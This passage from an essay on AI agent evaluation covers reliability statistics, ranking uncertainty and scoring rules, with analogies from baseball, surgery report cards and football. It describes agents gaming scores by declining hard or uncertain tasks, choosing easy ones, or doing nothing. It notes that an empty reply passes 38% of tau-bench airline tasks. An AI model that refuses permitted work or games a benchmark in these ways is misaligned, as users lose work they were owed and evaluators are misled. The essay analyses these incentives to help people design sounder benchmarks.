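Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A ranking by consistency can therefore differ from a ranking by accuracy.

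The study mainly detects frequent inconsistency. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs of a task and getting a perfect consistency score on it. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra and other later models have closed the gap. The researchers used only one agent design per benchmark, and another design might give different results.

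They left safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

### More runs or more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu separate the error that comes from run-to-run variation from the error that comes from the choice of tasks. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

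τ²/M + w/(NM)

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's true success probability across tasks, and w is the variance of a single run on a given task, averaged over tasks. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

In one simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, so an evaluator who does this could easily report a difference between two equally good agents.

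For an agent with a 1% failure rate, the best balance between running more tasks and repeating each task depends on how its failures arise. Suppose it attempts 200 tasks five times each. If it has the same 1% chance of failing every task, the standard error of its measured failure rate is 0.31 percentage points, the same as if it had attempted 1,000 different tasks once each. If it always fails 1% of tasks and always passes the rest, the standard error is 0.70 points, because the four extra runs per task add no information.

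An evaluator who only wants to know which agent is better on those 200 tasks can ignore the variation between tasks and find out by running each agent enough times. Most users want to know how an agent will do on their own tasks, which requires testing it on more tasks like theirs.

### How to report a close ranking

The simplest improvement is to print the number of failures and trials next to each score. Readers can see how close two agents are more easily from "one failure in 200" and "two failures in 200" than from 99.5% and 99.0%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two failure rates overlap, running from about 0.01% to 2.8% for the first agent and from 0.1% to 3.6% for the second.

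A leaderboard can also give each agent a range of possible ranks, as in the poker table. If two agents attempt separate task sets of the same size and one never fails, it is clearly better only if the other fails at least six times. In the 200-task example, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 98% chance of failing at most five times, so the evaluator could rarely rule out any such agent as the best.

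Evaluators often calculate ranges by resampling their results, but this method is unreliable for an agent with no recorded failures, because every resample also contains none and the agent appears certain to rank at or near the top. Comparing every pair of agents can produce false differences. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about two could appear different even if all ten agents were equal. A stricter threshold reduces these false differences but widens the ranges.

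A leaderboard can instead group agents into tiers, with the top tier containing the leader and every agent that isn't clearly worse, but an agent can then stay in the top tier because its test was imprecise. In the poker results, the top tier would include Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 30.1 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 7.5, but exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 30.8 with a standard error of 4.5.

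Tiers are still useful for deciding which agents to test further. The evaluator can retest only the top tier on fresh tasks, and should rank those agents by the new results alone, since some of them reached the top tier by luck.

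## When the scoring rewards playing safe

Even when a success adds 0.01 points and a failure subtracts 0.99, the size of the penalty alone doesn't reward caution. If the agent has to attempt every task, its average residual is a − p, where a is its chance of success and p is the expected success rate. The agent can't change p, so it gets the best average by making a as large as possible, just as it would if the evaluator counted successes.

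Suppose an agent can repair a program with a small patch that works 97% of the time or a rewrite that works 98% of the time. With a baseline of 0.99, the patch averages −0.02 and the rewrite −0.01. With a baseline of 0.50, they average +0.47 and +0.48. The rewrite is better by 0.01 either way. An agent that maximizes its average score is also indifferent to risk, so on a task with partial credit it has no preference between a guaranteed half point and a 50% chance of a full point.

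An agent benefits from caution only under further conditions. It may be able to decline tasks without penalty or choose easier ones, it may lose all future work after one bad failure, or its judge may weigh losses more heavily than gains. Even then, the scores affect the agent's behavior only if someone uses them, for example to train it or to choose between versions of it.

### Declining at no cost

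Suppose the evaluator gives a declined task a score of zero. An attempt still averages a − p, so the agent scores higher by declining whenever its chance of success is below the baseline. With p = 0.99, an agent that would succeed 98% of the time loses 0.01 points on average by trying. An agent that is slightly worse than the baseline at every task would score highest by declining them all.

Scoring a declined task as a failure, at −p, removes this incentive but creates another. The agent then gains by attempting anything it has the slightest chance of completing, even if a mistake would do real damage. In general, if declining scores s, an attempt pays when a − p is greater than s. An evaluator who wants the agent to try whenever its chance of success exceeds some threshold t should therefore set

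s = t − p

With a threshold of 75% and a baseline of 0.99, declining should score −0.24. The table compares three invented agents under three different scores for declining. Each agent has 1,000 tasks and a baseline of 0.99.

| | Completed | Failed | Declined | Total if declining scores 0 | Total if it scores −0.24 | Total if it scores −0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 985 | 15 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
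| Agent B | 597 | 3 | 400 | +3 | −93 | −393 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | −240 | −990 |

Agent B fails 0.5% of the tasks it attempts and Agent A fails 1.5%, so B looks three times as reliable if you count only attempted tasks. But B leaves 400 tasks undone. If the scoring doesn't penalize declining a task, B ranks first and even the agent that does nothing ranks above A.

The right threshold depends on how much a failure harms the user compared with how much a success helps. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, and declining does neither, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%.

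Many tests of language models instead reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly then gains 0.10 points on average by guessing, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring a correct answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. This is the same rule as s = t − p on a different scale, because in both cases an attempt has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of success is above t.

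### Agents that do nothing

Some benchmarks unintentionally give substantial credit for inaction. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In τ-bench's airline tasks, 38% of the requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. An agent that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks and scores 38% overall, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%.

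The retail tasks are less vulnerable, because only 6% are impossible. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a similar flaw. On tasks with no valid answer, its language model grader accepts an empty reply as correct.

Subtracting an expected result doesn't fix this. Suppose average agents correctly refuse 40% of the impossible airline requests and complete 30% of the possible ones. They would pass about 34 tasks out of 100. The agent that does nothing would pass 38, so it would score about 4 points above average.

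Tests that only check for forbidden actions have the same weakness. An agent that did nothing would match GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's test of whether a model attacks targets without permission. Counting correct steps can also reward inaction, as it did for the model in Fan and colleagues' study that gave up before it could make many mistakes.

In the GTO Wizard Benchmark for poker, the two players alternate between forced bets of half a big blind and one big blind, so an agent that always folds still loses, but by at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. Provost and colleagues measured that agent's loss at 64.6, with a standard error of 3.3. GPT-4o lost 64.9. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning lost 107.9, so it, like GPT-4, would have done better to fold every hand.

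That result doesn't mean the scoring is biased towards caution, because the players are trying to win chips, and a player who loses more by playing than by folding should fold. Nine models lost less than the folding agent, eight of them by a clear margin, so those eight would have lost more by folding every hand. At the other extreme, an agent that bet everything on every hand lost 380.6 big blinds per 100 hands.

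### Choosing easier tasks

An agent that can choose its tasks has a reason to avoid hard ones if the baseline is the same for easy and hard tasks. Suppose average agents complete 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, but the evaluator uses a baseline of 0.90 for both. A better-than-average agent that completes 99% and 70% averages +0.09 on easy tasks and −0.20 on hard ones. It scores higher by avoiding hard tasks, even though its advantage over other agents is larger there. If the evaluator instead uses the average agents' completion rate on each kind of task as the baseline, the agent averages +0.01 on easy tasks and +0.10 on hard ones, so it has a reason to choose the hard ones.

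Fielding percentage, baseball's traditional fielding statistic, has this fault. It is the share of a player's chances that he handles without an error, and a ball he never gets near usually doesn't count as a chance. Suppose 100 fly balls are hit towards each of two outfielders, and an average fielder would catch 84 of them. The faster man reaches 90 and drops two, for a fielding percentage of 97.8%. The slower man reaches 80 and drops one, for 98.8%. The slower man has the better percentage but makes nine fewer catches. Outs Above Average compares each man's catches with the average fielder's 84, so the balls he didn't reach count against him. The faster man scores +4 and the slower man scores −5.

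A fielder can also protect his fielding percentage by letting a difficult ball bounce. Statcast's *Abandon Rates* describes how analysts at the league's tracking system measured this. They noticed a catch that looked easy but had a catch probability of only 40%, and fielders had caught just 20 of 50 similar balls. On video, fielders gave up on about half of those balls and played them off the bounce, so they had caught 20 of the 25 they went for, or 80%.

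The 40% baseline reflects the average fielder's caution, so a bolder fielder can beat it. He probably wouldn't catch 80% of all 50 balls, because fielders are likely to give up on the harder ones. If he caught 80% of the balls that others go for and 40% of the rest, he would catch 60% overall and gain 0.20 points per ball. A fielder who always gave up would lose 0.40 points per ball.

A fielder is sometimes right to give up on a catch. An analyst watched 220 plays of varying difficulty, then more than 300 in which the fielder had to run back towards the wall. On balls with a catch probability below about 40%, fielders gave up less often near the wall than in the open. Statcast's explanation is that a ball hit to the wall will probably be a double anyway, so the fielder has little to lose by trying. In the open, a failed attempt can turn a single into a double or worse.

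Outs Above Average counts outs but not the extra bases a failed attempt gives away, so it can encourage too much risk. Suppose a catch in the open saves 0.8 runs compared with letting the ball bounce, and a failed attempt gives away 0.4. Trying then helps the team only if the chance of a catch is above one-third, but a fielder who wanted to maximize his outs would try no matter how small the chance was.

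### When one failure ends everything

If an agent is banned after its first bad failure, the better method may be one that would complete fewer tasks on average without the ban. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and two ways of doing them. The careful method completes 90% of tasks and stops harmlessly on the rest. The fast method completes 99% but fails badly on the other 1%. Without a ban, the fast method completes 99 tasks on average and the careful one 90. If the agent's owner withdraws it after the first bad failure, the fast method completes about 63 on average, because a bad failure usually ends the run early.

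Whether the resulting caution is a problem depends on how serious the failure is. If the fast method deletes a customer's database once in 100 tasks, the owner should prefer the careful one. If the failure is only a formatting error, avoiding the fast method means the owner gets less useful work done.

A cut-off can also discourage hard tasks even when the baseline is exactly right. Suppose two equally skilled surgeons each operate on 100 patients, whose risk of death is 1% for one surgeon and 10% for the other. Both surgeons have an average residual of zero. If a regulator investigates anyone with at least five more deaths than expected, the surgeon with low-risk patients has about a 0.05% chance of being investigated by bad luck, and the surgeon with high-risk patients has about a 7% chance. The regulator can reduce this difference by requiring a statistically significant excess instead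 of a fixed number of deaths, since that allows for the greater role of luck in high-risk operations.

A cut-off reverses the incentive for an agent that is behind. Suppose an agent has ten tasks left and, on each, can take a certain 0.7 points or gamble on an even chance of a full point or nothing. Playing safe earns 7 points in total, while gambling averages 5. If the agent needs 7 points to qualify for the next round, it should play safe, because it would qualify only 17% of the time by gambling. If it needs 8, playing safe is certain to fail and gambling succeeds 5% of the time. An agent that cares only about qualifying should then gamble, even though this lowers its average score. A leaderboard that rewards only first place gives trailing agents the same reason to take risks.

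### Surgeons and high-risk patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons still had reasons to avoid the sickest. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) note that a surgeon may know of risks that the adjustment misses. They add that even if the adjustment is right on average, results vary more among sicker patients, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

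Bad ratings had consequences for surgeons. According to the Commonwealth Fund, a study of 31 New York hospitals from 1989 to 2002 found that surgeons with poor results were more likely to change profession.

Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons changed whom they treated, using records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the previous year. By this measure, the illness of bypass patients fell by about 4% to 5% in the two states relative to the others. It didn't fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies.

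Heart attack patients' chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from an average of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points from 9.4%. Deaths in this group rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in another. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better, but Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

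Surgeons' survey answers support the idea that they avoided risk. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less willing to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. The state published results for bypasses but not for aortic repairs.

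Other studies found little or no avoidance. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) examined whether elderly New Yorkers had to leave the state for the operation. The share who had it out of state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Over the same period, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide.

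Dranove and colleagues reply that death rates among patients who have surgery will fall if surgeons choose healthier ones, even if nobody's care improves. Such selection can't fully explain Peterson and colleagues' result, because they found that New York's bypass patients had a higher risk going into surgery over time. The two studies measured illness differently and covered different years, so both may be right about their own data.

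Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, looked at New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999. A hospital performed about five fewer bypasses a month in the year after the state first identified it as having high mortality, or about 10% of the average hospital's volume. The decline was entirely among lower-risk patients. The hospital's risk-adjusted death rate also fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.8% before the warning. Patients or their doctors seem to have avoided these hospitals, which doesn't suggest that the hospitals were turning away sicker patients. But the study compared hospitals within one state, so it couldn't detect a reluctance to treat sicker patients that all of them shared.

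Evidence from England also counts against the claim. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes*, studied 111,431 patients diagnosed with bowel cancer between 2011 and 2015, before and after England began publishing surgeons' death rates. According to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018), the study found no evidence of risk-averse behavior or data manipulation, and deaths after planned surgery fell substantially. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) cautions in its announcement that a before-and-after study can't establish cause and effect. English bowel surgeons may also have had little to fear, since most performed too few operations for even a high death rate to stand out.

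Publishing results therefore doesn't always lead surgeons to avoid high-risk patients. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less risk-averse after some authorities stopped counting heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood. The change improved these patients' access to treatment, but it also hides bad care among them.

### When losses count for more than gains

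Some judges react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. Suppose a judge counts each lost point three times. On a task with a baseline of 0.50, an agent exactly as good as the baseline gains 0.50 half the time and loses the equivalent of 1.50 half the time, for an average of −0.50. If declining the task scores zero, the agent does better by declining than by attempting it.

Without that option, the extra weight doesn't change the agent's best strategy on a pass-or-fail task, which is still to maximize its chance of success. The weight does matter when results can take more than two values, because the agent can accept a lower average result in exchange for a smaller possible loss.

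Football coaches face this choice when they decide whether to kick or go for it on fourth down. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used 732 professional games played between 1998 and 2000 to estimate which option was better. He used only first quarters, when the score and the clock matter least. For each position on the field, he calculated by how many points a team could expect to outscore its opponent from there. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he estimated their chances from 4,733 third-down plays.

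Teams went for it on only nine of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, but they kicked on 959 of the 1,068 where going for it was better. The clearest mistake was kicking from two yards short of the opponent's goal line. A kick there is almost certain to earn three points, and a try for a touchdown has about a three-in-seven chance of earning seven, so the two are worth about the same in immediate points. But a failed try leaves the opponent in a poor position, with the ball next to its own goal line. Romer calculated that trying for the touchdown would add about three percentage points to the team's chance of winning, yet teams kicked all nine times they faced this decision.

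In another common situation, a team needs one yard and is 35 to 40 yards from the opponent's goal line. If it punts, it has a 51% chance of winning. If it goes for the yard, it succeeds 64% of the time, which raises the chance to 57%, and fails 36% of the time, which lowers it to 47%. Going for it therefore gives a 53% chance of winning. Compared with punting, the average gain is 0.64 × 6 = 3.8 percentage points and the average loss is 0.36 × 4 = 1.4. To prefer the punt, a coach would have to weigh losses about 2.7 times as heavily as gains. Teams punted or kicked about half the time.

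Coaches were cautious even when they should have gambled. Romer examined 3,065 fourth downs after the first quarter on which the team was far enough behind to benefit from extra risk. Going for it was the better choice 1,147 times according to his first-quarter analysis, which doesn't allow for that benefit, but teams went for it only 596 times.

Critics doubt that the gains would last if teams went for it more often on fourth down. Aaron Schatz, who edited the website Football Outsiders, told Scientific American that opponents would change how they defended. Romer found that 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts turned out almost exactly as his third-down figures predicted, but this doesn't show how defenses would respond to many more attempts. Romer also estimated that better fourth-down decisions throughout the game would win a team only about one more game every three seasons.

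Romer couldn't tell whether coaches, owners or fans disliked losing a gamble, or whether coaches misjudged the odds. He predicted that better data would change coaches' behavior only if they were misjudging. Teams in his study went for it on 10% of the fourth downs where he thought they should. In Brill and colleagues' data from 2018 to 2022, coaches went for it 49% of the time when the case for doing so was clear. The two studies define a correct decision differently, but a rise this large suggests that earlier coaches were cautious partly because they misjudged the odds.

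### Scoring that doesn't reward inaction

An evaluator can prevent most unwanted caution by scoring every task the agent receives, including those it declines, abandons or hands back to a person. The baseline for each task should reflect its difficulty. If the agent chooses its own work, the evaluator also has to count the opportunities the agent passed up, as Outs Above Average does with balls that a fielder lets drop.

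The evaluator should announce the penalties for failing and declining before the test. An agent needs to know them to decide sensibly whether to try, and an evaluator who sets them afterwards can choose the winner. In the earlier table, Agents A and B tie if declining scores −0.02, which corresponds to a threshold of 97%. Any higher threshold puts B ahead, and any lower one puts A ahead. The threshold can vary by task, for example 95% for sending a payment and 50% for drafting an email that the user will check.

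The scoring should also penalize questions to the user, or an agent can reduce its failures by asking about everything. Suppose an interruption reduces the task's value to the user by 2%. A question is then worth asking if it raises the chance of success from 95% to 99%, but not if it raises it from 98% to 99%.

A leaderboard should show completed, failed and declined tasks separately, because a single total can hide how an agent earned its score. A buyer learns much more from "597 completed, 3 failed, 400 declined" than from a failure rate of 0.5%. Reviewers can also read a sample of the declined tasks to see how many the agent should have attempted.

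An agent that does nothing takes almost no effort to test, and its score gives readers a minimum to compare with. Zhu and colleagues propose a checklist for agent benchmarks that includes baseline comparisons of this general kind. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an empty reply scores 38%, which makes a score of 60% less impressive.

When refusing is sometimes correct, the evaluator can pair each impossible request with a similar possible one, such as changing a non-refundable ticket and changing a refundable one. If agents get credit only for handling both correctly, an agent that does nothing and an agent that grants every request both score zero.
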